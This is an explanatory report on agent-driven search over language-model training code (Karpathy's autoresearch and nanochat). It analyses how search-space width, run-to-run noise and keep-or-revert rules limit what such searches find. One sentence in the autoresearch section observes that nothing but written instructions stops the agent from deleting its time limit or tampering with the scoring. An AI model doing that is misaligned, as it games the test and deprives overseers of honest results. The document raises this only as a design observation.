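# How far automated AI research can go: search-space width, noise, and the move from tuning to architecture and objectives

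## What automated search over AI training is, and what a ceiling would mean

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers: they propose a change to how a model learns, run the experiment, and decide from the result what to try next. Its most developed form so far is search over training code. An agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs on its own) changes the program that trains another model, checks whether the new version scores better, keeps or drops the change, and repeats. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, notes that Google, Microsoft and other labs have for years used AutoML, a family of methods that also loop through experiments to choose data, network designs and settings. Those methods mostly pick the next trial by random variation or an evolutionary algorithm. More recently, language models have begun to make that choice and write the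 code for it.

How far such a loop can go matters because one that keeps finding better network designs and learning rules speeds up the same field that builds the agents. If it soon runs out of useful changes, it only saves researchers some weeks of tedious work. Kahn connects this kind of loop with recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves its own code, though the agent in his example works on a model much smaller than itself.

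### What there is to change in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training run sets. The training program gives the model a batch of text and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Most of the examples here come from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. Its author is Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. One record nanochat run took 7,226 of these steps, each on about a million tokens.

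That cycle involves many choices. The shallowest level is *configuration*, the settings that can be changed without changing the program's code, such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the batch size. Halving the batch size from 524,000 tokens to 262,000 is a configuration change.

*Architecture* is which operations a network contains and how they connect. For example, adding a "smear gate" to nanochat changes its architecture. The gate is a small component that mixes some of the previous token's representation into each token's own. Adding it requires new code because no existing setting would produce it.

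The *objective* layer covers what training optimises and how it uses the loss to update the weights. Nanochat trains on next-token prediction and updates its weights with two learning rules, Muon and AdamW. Someone could train the same model to predict the next two tokens instead of one, or replace Muon with a new rule. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a search that included this layer. Agents could change only the optimizer (the learning rule), the schedules, the initial weights and some settings of a small model. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

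Tuning and architecture overlap in places. In Karpathy's code, one short settings string controls how far back in the text each attention layer can look, and changing it alters how the network connects.

### The autoresearch loop

The standard small example of such a search is *autoresearch*, which Karpathy (2026) released in March. It runs on one GPU and has three files that matter. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the scoring function, and the agent must leave it alone. `train.py`, about 630 lines, holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` holds the human's instructions in plain English. One trial goes like this:

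1. The agent reads the instructions and the current state of the code, and picks an idea.
2. It edits `train.py`.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes of clock time, then scores it on validation text, which the model has not trained on.
4. If the score improved, the agent commits the change to the version history. If not, it resets the file. After a crash it tries a few fixes and then gives up on the idea.
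5. It starts again, and never stops to ask the human anything.

That makes about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night.

The score is validation bits per byte. The scoring function adds up the model's loss over the validation text, which comes out in natural-logarithm units called nats, and converts it:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

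A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when a change alters how the program splits text into tokens. The walk-through *karpathy/autoresearch* points out that no code prevents the agent from deleting the time limit or tampering with the scoring. Only the written instructions forbid it, and in Karpathy's setup they were enough.

Under the five-minute limit, a change that teaches the model more per step can lose if it slows each step down. Halving the batch size gives more steps in the same time. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) describes a 10.5-hour session in which this was the largest single gain, out of a total improvement of 2.8%. The limit ties every result to the hardware, since a faster GPU fits in more training. It also favours changes that help early in training. In the Hacker News thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (posted by hopechong,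 2026), a commenter named herf worried about changes that help for five minutes and then hold the model back.

### The nanochat result

Karpathy's best-known result partly addresses that worry, because he tried the changes on a larger model. He ran a private version of autoresearch on nanochat itself. By his count, as Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) reports it, the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model, and about 20 of them gave additive improvements. He then applied those changes to a 24-layer model.

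The test there was "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a score that combines 22 evaluations. GPT-2 scores 0.256525, and its original training took 168 hours and cost roughly 43,000 dollars. Karpathy writes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that the agent's changes cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The launch command differed from the previous record's only in the amount of training text per parameter, which he cut from 9.5 tokens to 8.7. With the improved recipe, the model still beat GPT-2 despite the shorter training.

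*The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists several of the changes the agent found. One was to attention, the part of the network that sets how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. Nanochat rescales the vectors it compares in attention to a standard length, which limits how far apart the scores can be, so attention was spread too thinly over the text. The agent added a multiplier that sharpens it. The agent also added regularisation, a mild pull toward smaller weights that discourages memorising, to the value embeddings, which had none. These are extra lookup tables that feed information about each token into the attention layers. Other changes included a wider attention window, different AdamW constants and better initial weights.

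All of this is ordinary, but Karpathy had already tuned the starting setup by hand for months, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

### "Only tuning"

In a Hacker News thread posted just after the release, a commenter named abeppu objected that almost all the improvements on Karpathy's chart were changes of settings, and asked how the agent would compare with Bayesian optimisation given the same number of five-minute runs. Bayesian optimisation is a standard tuning method that fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try.

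Karpathy named three differences between the agent and conventional tuning. The agent can change code arbitrarily, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of settings. It runs one trial at a time and learns as it goes, so it can close in on a good value instead of sweeping through a grid. It also needs no human in the loop. The second difference applies only to grid sweeps, because Bayesian optimisation also learns from each trial, but conventional tuners do lack the freedom to edit code.

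He also conceded that many of the changes did seem to be tuning, and he had briefly considered the name "autotune". He wrote that the models at the time came across as "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. He attributed the lack of novel research half to the models' capability and half to how people were using them. Two weeks later, when the objection came up again in hopechong's thread as "reinventing hyper-parameter tuning", he called it "wrong and short-sighted" but again granted that the agent defaults to something like tuning unless given more specific instructions.

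The critics' best reply came from janalsncm in the same thread, who argued that whatever the agent could do in theory, Bayesian optimisation would have found the vast majority of its actual changes much faster, "if properly parameterized". That condition is important. Any tuner could have set the attention multiplier well, since it is a single number, but only after someone had noticed that it was missing and written the line of code that uses it. Batch size and learning rate need no such step, so the critics' case is strong for them.

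Karpathy's better evidence is a second round of the search, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a community project for fast training. Most of what it found was tuning, but it also added the smear gate and a new skip connection (a path that carries information around some of the layers), and both helped. These are architecture changes, so the agent does go beyond adjusting the configuration when someone directs it to. Both ideas had already been published, so the round shows an agent choosing and implementing known designs, not inventing new ones. abeppu's question is empirical, and researchers have since benchmarked search methods on the autoresearch task.

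### Three things "ceiling" can mean

Suppose the best result so far has not improved for 200 trials. Saying that the search has reached its ceiling could mean any of three things, and the flat curve looks the same in each case.

The trouble may lie in the measurement. Two runs of the same program give different scores, so there is a smallest gain that an experiment can confirm, and real improvements below that size pass unnoticed. If single runs have standard deviation *s*, and an experimenter averages *n* runs of the old program and *n* of the new, then a difference stands out (at two standard errors) only if it exceeds about

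$$2s\sqrt{2/n}$$

Karpathy ran an identical 24-layer training command seven times. The CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2. Their standard deviation is about 0.005, so a gain measured from one run of each program has to be near 0.015 to count. Confirming a gain of 0.002 would take more than 50 runs of each. The agent's own 24-layer gain is large enough to distinguish from noise, with five runs averaging 0.2690 against 0.2571 for the earlier seven. Bits per byte is a steadier measure, which is one reason to search on it, but the loop trains each candidate once and accepts any lower score. A commenter in simonpure's thread noticed that the last "improvement" on the public chart only changed the random seed from 42 to 137. The same seed did not help in a later session. Repeated runs of unchanged code are needed to establish this measurement ceiling.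 Without them, a count of kept changes shows how often the loop accepted a change, not how often a change improved training.

A flat curve may instead reflect the limit of the searcher, meaning the best that a given agent can find with its instructions and budget. Running a different searcher on the same search space can reveal this. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that Recursive's system reached 0.9109 bits per byte on the autoresearch task, where the previous best was 0.9372. The company equates this to a 1.3-fold speed-up. The search space therefore still contained improvements that earlier searches had not found. The choice of model also makes a large difference. In a later NanoGPT experiment without internet access, Prime Intellect found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models it tried, although no run produced a fundamentally new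 method. A plateau from March 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what newer agents would find.

Comparisons of automated search need to specify whether the budget is time or compute, because which setup does better can depend on the unit. When the cloud-software team SkyPilot gave the autoresearch agent 16 GPUs, it matched the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time but used twice the GPU-hours, as a commenter in hopechong's thread pointed out.

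The search space has its own ceiling, which is the best average score that any permitted program could reach. For autoresearch, a permitted program is any version of `train.py` that trains for five minutes on the given GPU and data. Nobody can compute this ceiling. The unpredictability of the text sets a lower limit on bits per byte, but that limit is well below anything a five-minute model attains. In practice, the only evidence comes from new records, each of which shows that there was at least that much room for improvement. That room can be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, follows the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, where the time has dropped from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over 77 records.

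This ceiling also depends on which files the agent may edit. The nanochat record just before the agent's cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly by using a new training dataset. That saving was more than twice the agent's in relative terms. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success before a user named ddudek suggested the one that worked. In the public autoresearch repository, the data is handled in `prepare.py`, which the agent is told not to edit, so an agent that follows its instructions could not find that gain however long it ran.

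## How the width of the search space changes what a search can find

Letting an agent edit more files cannot lower the ceiling of its search space, because every program it could write before is still allowed. But it also gives the agent many more ways to waste a trial. Whether the wider space leads to better results within a given budget depends on how common the good changes are and how large the best of them are. An assessor can roughly estimate both before running a long search.

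### Sizing a search space

The easiest search spaces to describe are lists of numeric settings. The obvious measure of their width is the number of settings. This number matters a great deal for grid search, which tries a few values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. With four values per setting, four settings need 256 runs and seven need 16,384.

That count exaggerates the difficulty, because most settings hardly matter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, trained small neural networks on eight image-classification data sets, drawing seven settings at random for each run. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each setting affected the scores. On any one data set, only one to four of the seven had much effect, a number they call the effective dimension. The learning rate always mattered, but the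 other important settings changed from one data set to the next, so nobody could have known in advance which settings to drop.

Suppose a problem has two settings and only the learning rate matters. A grid of nine runs tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random draws test nine different ones. This is why random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100. The chance that a random search succeeds doesn't depend directly on the number of settings at all. If the good region fills a fraction *v* of the space, the chance of landing in it at least once in *T* trials is

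$$1-(1-v)^T$$

If a region fills 1% of the space, random search has a 63% chance of landing in it at least once in 100 trials and a 95% chance in 300. So for numeric settings, a few dozen random runs are a better guide to the difficulty of a search than the number of settings.

Random search has limits. Bergstra and Bengio also tested it on a model with 32 settings, against an expert who adjusted the settings by hand and followed up promising results with finer grids. Random search matched the expert on four of seven data sets, did better on one and did worse on the other two.

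A menu of components is a different kind of space, because its choices are discrete and the number of combinations multiplies with each one. *NATS-Bench* (2020), a benchmark for architecture search, builds each network by stacking copies of a small block called a cell. A cell has 4 nodes joined by 6 connections, and each connection takes one of 5 operations, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. A companion space varies the network's size, with 8 possible widths at each of 5 places, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 networks. Combining the two spaces would give 512 million networks.

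The widely used DARTS search space contains an enormous number of architectures, but nearly all of them perform about the same. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, put its size at 10¹⁸ architectures and that of the NASNet space at 10³⁵. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew 214 architectures at random from the DARTS space and trained each one in full on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photos. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

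Counting the possible programs isn't useful when an agent can edit code freely, because a 630-line training file has an astronomical number of possible versions and almost all of them crash. An assessor can instead measure density, the fraction of sampled programs that meet some threshold. That fraction depends on who or what proposes the programs as well as on the space itself. An assessor can also log the agent's first few hundred proposals and sort them by whether they change a setting, the architecture or the objective. If 95% of them change a setting, the search is effectively a configuration search, whatever the agent is allowed to do.

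### Hit rates and tails

If a fraction *p* of trials are hits, and a hit improves the score by *m* on average, the expected gain per trial is *p* × *m*. This product predicts the best single result of a long search poorly, because that result depends on how often a hit is much larger than average (the tail of the distribution).

A simple model makes the difference visible. Assume that small gains are common and large ones rare, following an exponential distribution with mean *m*. Then a single trial gains more than *x* with probability $p\,e^{-x/m}$, and all *n* trials fall short of *x* with probability $(1-p\,e^{-x/m})^n$. Setting this to one half and solving for *x* gives the median of the best gain:

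$$x \approx m \ln\!\left(\frac{np}{\ln 2}\right)$$

The table compares a narrow space with two wide ones that each have a tenth of its hit rate. The entries are the median best gain, in percent.

| Trials | Narrow: 10% hits, mean gain 0.2% | Wide: 1% hits, mean gain 1% | Wide: 1% hits, mean gain 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.45 | 4.97 | 1.24 |

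The wide space with large gains has half the narrow space's expected gain per trial, but it overtakes the narrow space after about 120 trials, a little more than one night of autoresearch. If the wide space's hits are only a quarter larger than the narrow space's, it needs about 690,000 trials to catch up, or 19 years of nightly runs at that rate.

This happens because the mean gain multiplies the logarithm, while the hit rate is inside it. Each tenfold increase in trials adds 2.3 × *m* to the best gain, however rare the hits are. If widening the space only adds candidates that yield no gain and leaves the size of the hits unchanged, the wide search never catches up and needs ten times as many trials to reach any given result.

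The model covers only the single best change, but autoresearch keeps each improvement and builds on it. If the gains add up, the total after *n* trials is about *n* × *p* × *m*, and the narrow space stays ahead until it runs out of hits, which can happen quickly with a short list of settings. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of 700 changes, or just under 3%. Spread evenly, the 11% saving comes to about half a percent per change. Forecasting requires knowing whether one or two of the 20 produced most of the saving, and the average doesn't show that. Because of noise, the largest apparent gain in a long search is also partly luck.

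Bergstra and Bengio widened their search space from seven settings to nine by letting the search choose how to preprocess the images. Many of the new options hurt performance, and random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grid consistently. But from 64 trials onward, it found better networks than the narrower search had.

### Architecture search before language models

Neural architecture search faced this trade-off years before agents began to edit training code. Zoph and Le (2016) started the modern wave of this work with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. A small network, the controller, designed an image classifier one choice at a time: the height, width and number of filters in each layer, and which earlier layers feed into it. They trained each design on CIFAR-10, measured its accuracy on held-out images, and used that accuracy as the reward for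 adjusting the controller. The search used 800 GPUs and trained 12,800 networks.

One of their comparisons bears directly on width. With every filter moving across the image one pixel at a time, the search ended at a network with a 5.50% error rate. They then let the controller also choose a step of one, two or three pixels for each layer, and it ended at 6.01%. One-pixel steps were still on the menu, so the good designs had not gone away. The search just failed to find anything as good among so many more candidates. (They report one result for each version, so luck may explain part of the gap.)

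They got their best network after narrowing the search space again by hand. They fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each. This reduced the error to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, also by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%, slightly below the 3.74% of a similar network designed by people.

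For language modelling, Zoph and Le searched a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies repeatedly as it reads text. The controller tried 15,000 of them, or one in four trillion. The best reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a small text collection, against a previous record of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is left to choose between, so lower is better. Trying so small a fraction of the designs could succeed only because good cells were far more common than one in four trillion.

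Human-designed networks were still competitive with searched ones in 2018, when *What is neural architecture search?* (Li and Talwalkar) compared the leading results. On CIFAR-10, the best searched network had 2.13% error and the best human-designed one had 2.31%. On the Penn Treebank, the human design had the lower perplexity, 54.4 against 55.7. Li and Talwalkar also point out that people build these search spaces around architectures that already work, so the methods are not fully automatic.

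When a search space already contains so much human knowledge, a sophisticated search method may add little. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this with a simple method that draws architectures at random, trains each for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. In two GPU-days it tried more than 300 architectures on the Penn Treebank and reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better). ENAS, a leading method with a trained controller, had a published score of 56.3, which Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce. On CIFAR-10, random search had 2.85% error and ENAS 2.89%. Random search had looked much weaker in earlier papers because it was given very few tries, in one case a single architecture.

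Li and Talwalkar also combined random sampling with weight sharing, a shortcut that trains one large network containing every candidate and scores each candidate by running only its part. This scored 55.5, where lower is better, compared with 55.7 for DARTS, the elaborate method whose search space they used. When they repeated their own search with different seeds, it scored 56.5. Because one method's score can change by a full point between runs, a difference of 0.2 is very weak evidence for ranking one method above another.

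Yang and colleagues then compared eight search methods on five image data sets. For each method, they used the same training recipe for eight architectures it had found and eight drawn at random from the same space. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. In 13 of the 40 pairings of method and data set, the searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones. Changing only the training recipe moved accuracy by more than three points. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) offers one possible reason for such weak results. It found that the ENAS controller had learned almost nothing meaningful about the architectures it was generating, so it was close to a random sampler that used a lot of compute.

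White and colleagues give the rule that the best of *k* random trials is expected to lie in the top 100/*k* percent of the space, which for 214 trials is roughly the top half percent. In the DARTS space, the best of 214 was only 0.53 points above the average, so a better search method could have gained little more. Random search does well in a space like that because people removed most of the bad options before the search began. The result is evidence about that space and doesn't show that search methods are interchangeable everywhere.

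In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of restoring options to the search space by running random search and their own guided method, which uses weight sharing and a trained controller, on three progressively larger spaces of image classifiers. The scores are percent accuracy on held-out images from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

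| Search space | Size | Average random network | Best of 250 random | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1 ± 0.8 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1 ± 1.5 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| MobileNetV3-like | 10⁴³ | 71.7 ± 1.7 | 74.9 | 76.6 |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because their networks had to meet the same speed target. The smaller space used layer widths from an earlier search that took more compute, while in the enlarged space the search had to pick each width from seven multiples of a plain default. With this change, the average random network scored two points lower, and guided search's lead over the best of 250 random networks grew from 0.7 points to 1.6. Random sampling did worse even though training 250 networks took roughly ten times as much compute as one guided search.

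The spread of the scores also nearly doubled in the larger space, which would help a long search in the simple model but did not here. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 250 would lie about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, at 76.3 in both spaces. The actual best was 75.6 in the smaller space and 74.8 in the larger. Most of the added variation was toward low scores. The overall spread can grow without raising the best scores, so an assessor who wants to know whether a wider space will help has to look at the upper tail itself.

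Guided search gained only 0.1 points from the wider space, which is within its run-to-run variation. The wider space did let Bender and colleagues stop relying on the inherited layer widths. When they set the widths by a simple doubling rule and searched over everything else, test accuracy was 73.5% or 74.0%, depending on the rule. With the inherited widths it was 75.0%, and when the search chose the widths it was 75.3%. Automating that choice can be useful, but the search mostly recovered something already known.

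### Programs built from basic operations

All of these menus contain parts that people invented. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all of these parts. Its search writes a whole learning algorithm as three short functions: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one updates the memory after seeing the right answer. The instructions come from 65 mathematical operations of about high-school level, with no derivatives or machine-learning concepts. The update function can use 58 of them, so four instructions allow 58⁴, or about 11 million, sequences of operations, not counting the choice of which numbers each instruction reads and writes.

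To measure how sparse this space is, Real and colleagues generated random programs and counted those that beat a hand-designed reference. They made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function to that of a known solution. Even so, only one program in 10⁷ beat the reference on linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship and is about the simplest task in the field. On harder variants, as few as one in 10¹² did. Their system could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core. At that speed, a single core would need about three years to find one of the rarest successful programs.

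Evolutionary search did far better. It keeps a population of programs, copies a good one, changes the copy at random and discards the oldest. On linear regression it was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. On nonlinear data, random search found nothing, while evolution found a two-layer neural network and the code to train it. Real and colleagues attribute this to stepping stones, partial improvements that survive and become starting points for later ones. The simple model above treats every trial as an independent draw, so a search that builds on earlier trials can succeed in a sparse space even where the model predicts failure.

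For the main experiment, they dropped the restrictions, started from empty programs and ran 10,000 processes. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy at telling pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, compared with 82.22% for a conventional two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. The improvement was real, but the baseline was weak. The search space contained an enormous number of programs, but they processed one example at a time and had no loops, so they could not express convolutions or batch normalisation, which good image classifiers of the time relied on.

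### What a language model changes

A random sampler gives every candidate the same chance. A language model proposes some edits far more readily than others, because it has learned from a great many papers and programs. If *q(x)* is the probability that it proposes change *x*, and *H* is the set of changes that would improve the score, then its hit rate is

$$p = \sum_{x \in H} q(x)$$

The training task and the permitted edits determine the set *H*, so it is the same for every searcher. Prior knowledge changes only *q*, moving probability away from code that crashes and toward code that the searcher has reason to think will work.

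At autoresearch's 12 trials an hour, a hit rate of one in 10⁷ would mean waiting about 95 years for each hit. Karpathy's agent, which was free to rewrite the whole training program, kept about one change in 35. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the agent only had to improve a strong program, while AutoML-Zero's random programs had to work from nothing. Still, without a language model's prior knowledge, a search over arbitrary code that takes five minutes per trial would be hopeless. Architecture search had high hit rates because people narrowed the options in advance. A language model uses its own knowledge to choose which changes to propose, so the options don't have to be narrowed first.

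The objection is that the same knowledge keeps the search close to published ideas. If the language model gives a change a one-in-a-million probability, that change has a 0.07% chance of coming up in 700 trials, even if it is the best in the space. Real and colleagues said that human-designed building blocks bias a search toward human-designed algorithms, and White and colleagues warn that too much domain knowledge makes a search less likely to find truly novel architectures. Both were discussing explicitly defined search spaces. A language model's bias is harder to inspect because nobody has a list of what it will never propose. In terms of the simple model, the prior raises the hit rate but may exclude the largest gains. If it does, the search would find many modest gains early and then level off, even though it was free to write code that would produce larger ones.

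The nanochat and NanoGPT searches found no fundamentally new methods. The agents' priors could be holding them back, but the searches could also be finding known ideas because those are the ones that work. AutoML-Zero had no papers to imitate, yet its best program added noise to the input, normalised its gradients and accumulated its weights over training, all of which closely resemble published techniques. An agent's arrival at a published idea is therefore only weak evidence that its prior is holding it back. A search can also be valuable without new ideas, since nobody has tried most combinations of the published ones on any given training program.

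The prior is also easier to change than a menu. Karpathy's pointer to modded-nanogpt shifted it, and a different model, a reading list or a record of earlier failures would shift it too. To test directly how far the prior limits a search, one could take an improvement published after the model's training data ends, confirm that it works on the task, and see whether an agent without internet access ever proposes it.

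## How much noise a search can tolerate before it stops finding real gains

A good proposal helps a search only if experiments can distinguish it from a useless one. Scores vary between runs of the same program because each run starts from different random weights and may process the training text in a different order. Judging any change therefore requires knowing how large that variation is.

### Measuring the noise

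1. Train the unchanged baseline about ten times, with a different seed each time.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the final scores. This is the run-to-run noise, *s*.
3. Decide how many runs each candidate will get, and work out the smallest gain that this number of runs can reliably detect.
4. Treat smaller gains as unproven, and measure *s* again after any large change to the program.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems. Its framework reruns a fixed baseline with several seeds before attributing any improvement to the agent.

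Three baseline runs are too few, because the 95% confidence interval for *s* then runs from half the estimate to six times the estimate. With ten runs, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

Repeat runs need different seeds to measure noise. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a 163-million-parameter model twice with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Repeats like that would suggest there is no noise. But fixing the seed doesn't make a comparison noise-free, because a candidate whose code draws random numbers in a different order will start from different weights.

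Few projects publish how noisy their results are. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) ran the unchanged record program for the NanoGPT speedrun ten times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports noise for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each source of randomness. Thomas did three runs of each kind. The table shows the standard deviation of the final loss, in nats per token.

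| Program | Everything random | Only initial weights vary | Only later randomness varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 124M (djdumpling) | 0.0015 | | |
| 300M model (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 0.0082 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 |
| GPT-2-style, 163M (Thomas) | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

(The last row comes from the losses in Thomas's post. Thomas's own figures for the last two columns are higher, because the calculation there leaves out the division by the number of runs.)

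Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* offers an indirect check on the speedrun figure. Its verifier accepts a record only if the mean of eight runs is below 3.27859, rather than the official target of 3.28. A method that only matches the official target should pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs.

The noise varies more than tenfold even among these small language models, so a figure from one project can't be relied on in another. It can also change within a project. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation between seeds for 111-million-parameter models, except at high constant learning rates, where the loss sometimes spiked and never fully recovered. When djdumpling trained on short texts first and longer ones later, the noise rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023.

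In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran each of several search methods on the autoresearch task three times for 24 hours. The standard deviation of the best score was between 0.0001 and 0.0046 bits per byte, depending on the method. This measures the spread between whole searches, which includes luck in what each search happened to try, so it can't be used as an estimate of how much one program's score moves on a rerun. The best methods improved the score from 0.991 to between 0.974 and 0.977. If 20 equal changes had produced that improvement, each would have been worth less than 0.001, so judging single changes on this task requires knowing the rerun noise at least that precisely.

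### How many runs a gain needs

By the rule given earlier, a difference between two averages of *n* runs stands out if it exceeds about two standard errors (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level), where one standard error is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. But a true gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measurement is as likely to come out too low as too high. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *d* to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the number of runs per arm, meaning for each of the two programs:

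$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

With one run of each program, a search can therefore reliably detect only gains of about 4*s*. With eight runs of each it can detect gains of about 1.4*s*, and with 16, about 1*s*. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

On the speedrun, with *s* at 0.0014, confirming a gain of 0.0005 takes about 125 runs per arm. Thomas tested several changes with one run each, and their apparent benefits ranged from 0.013 to 0.09. The largest came from a better learning-rate schedule and is clear from a single run. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, appeared to give a gain of 0.014. Confirming that would take about 30 runs per arm, or roughly $3,000 at Thomas's price of just over $50 a run.

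To measure what a change gains, the experimenter also has to compare programs trained for the same number of steps. djdumpling added a small learned gate to the attention layers and used the improvement to shorten training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. The average loss over ten runs was 3.27865, against 3.27941 for the old program, and djdumpling reports a p-value of 0.0014. That value matches a test of the new program's mean loss against the contest's 3.28 target, which the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* require at p < 0.01. The new program beat the old one by only 1.3 standard errors, but the old one had trained for 30 more steps. When djdumpling cut the old program to 1,410 steps, its loss rose to 3.28316, so at equal length the gate lowered the loss by 0.0045, or about ten standard errors.

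### The best of many useless changes

A search that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck. Suppose none of *n* changes has any effect and each gets one run. The scores then scatter around the baseline with standard deviation *s*, and the best one will appear to gain an average of 2.5*s* if *n* is 100 and 3.1*s* if *n* is 700. This selection bias is often called the winner's curse.

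On the speedrun, 3.1*s* is 0.0044, almost exactly the real gain from djdumpling's gate. So in a search of 700 single runs, a real improvement of that size would look no better than the luckiest useless change. Ten runs of each program are enough to tell the two apart.

These figures assume that different candidates' errors are independent, which they often aren't. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias on 58 classification datasets by comparing the candidate with the best test score against the one a separate validation set would have picked. The difference grew from 0.11 accuracy points with 2 candidates to 0.27 with 80. A common theoretical bound predicted 1.30 points at 80, about five times the measured difference. Candidates scored on the same test examples probably share much of their error, and shared error can't change which one scores highest.

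### Why a low hit rate fills the results with false gains

Suppose that 5% of useless changes pass the test and 80% of real improvements do. If *p* is the hit rate, the false share of accepted changes is

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)}{0.05\,(1-p)+0.8\,p}$$

| Hit rate | Real gains accepted per 1,000 trials | Useless changes accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
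| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 86% |

(A two-sided test at the 5% level passes only 2.5% of useless changes as gains, because the other 2.5% look like losses. With that stricter test, the false share is 11% at a 20% hit rate and 60% at a 2% hit rate.)

If widening a search lowers its hit rate from 20% to 2%, the share of accepted changes that bring no real gain rises from 20% to 75%, even though the test is as strict as before. To bring that share back down to 20%, the test must pass only 0.4% of useless changes, which takes about twice as many runs per candidate. With a fixed budget, the wider search can then try only about half as many ideas.

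### How keep-or-revert rules accumulate false gains

Autoresearch keeps any change whose single run beats the recorded score. If it tried 700 useless changes, it would keep about six, because each lucky record makes the next one harder to reach. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, so this kind of luck can't explain them all. But real gains also lead to more false ones. Right after a large real improvement, the recorded score contains little luck, so the next useless change has a nearly even chance of beating it.

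The same rule can reject real gains. After 100 useless trials, the recorded score is about 2.5*s* better than the program's true average. A change with a true gain of 1*s* then has a 7% chance of beating that score. One lucky run therefore makes the running best go flat while improvements are still available.

Retraining the current program for every comparison avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose that hits improve the program by 1*s* and every other change worsens it by 0.25*s*. With one fresh run of each program, the loop accepts 76% of the hits and 43% of the harmful changes. At a hit rate of 20%, the program improves by an average of 0.07*s* per trial. At 2%, it gets worse by an average of 0.09*s* per trial, even though every accepted change looked like a gain. The break-even hit rate is about 12%. Widening a search can therefore make the program get worse over time if it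 pushes the hit rate below that level, even when every good idea is still in the search space.

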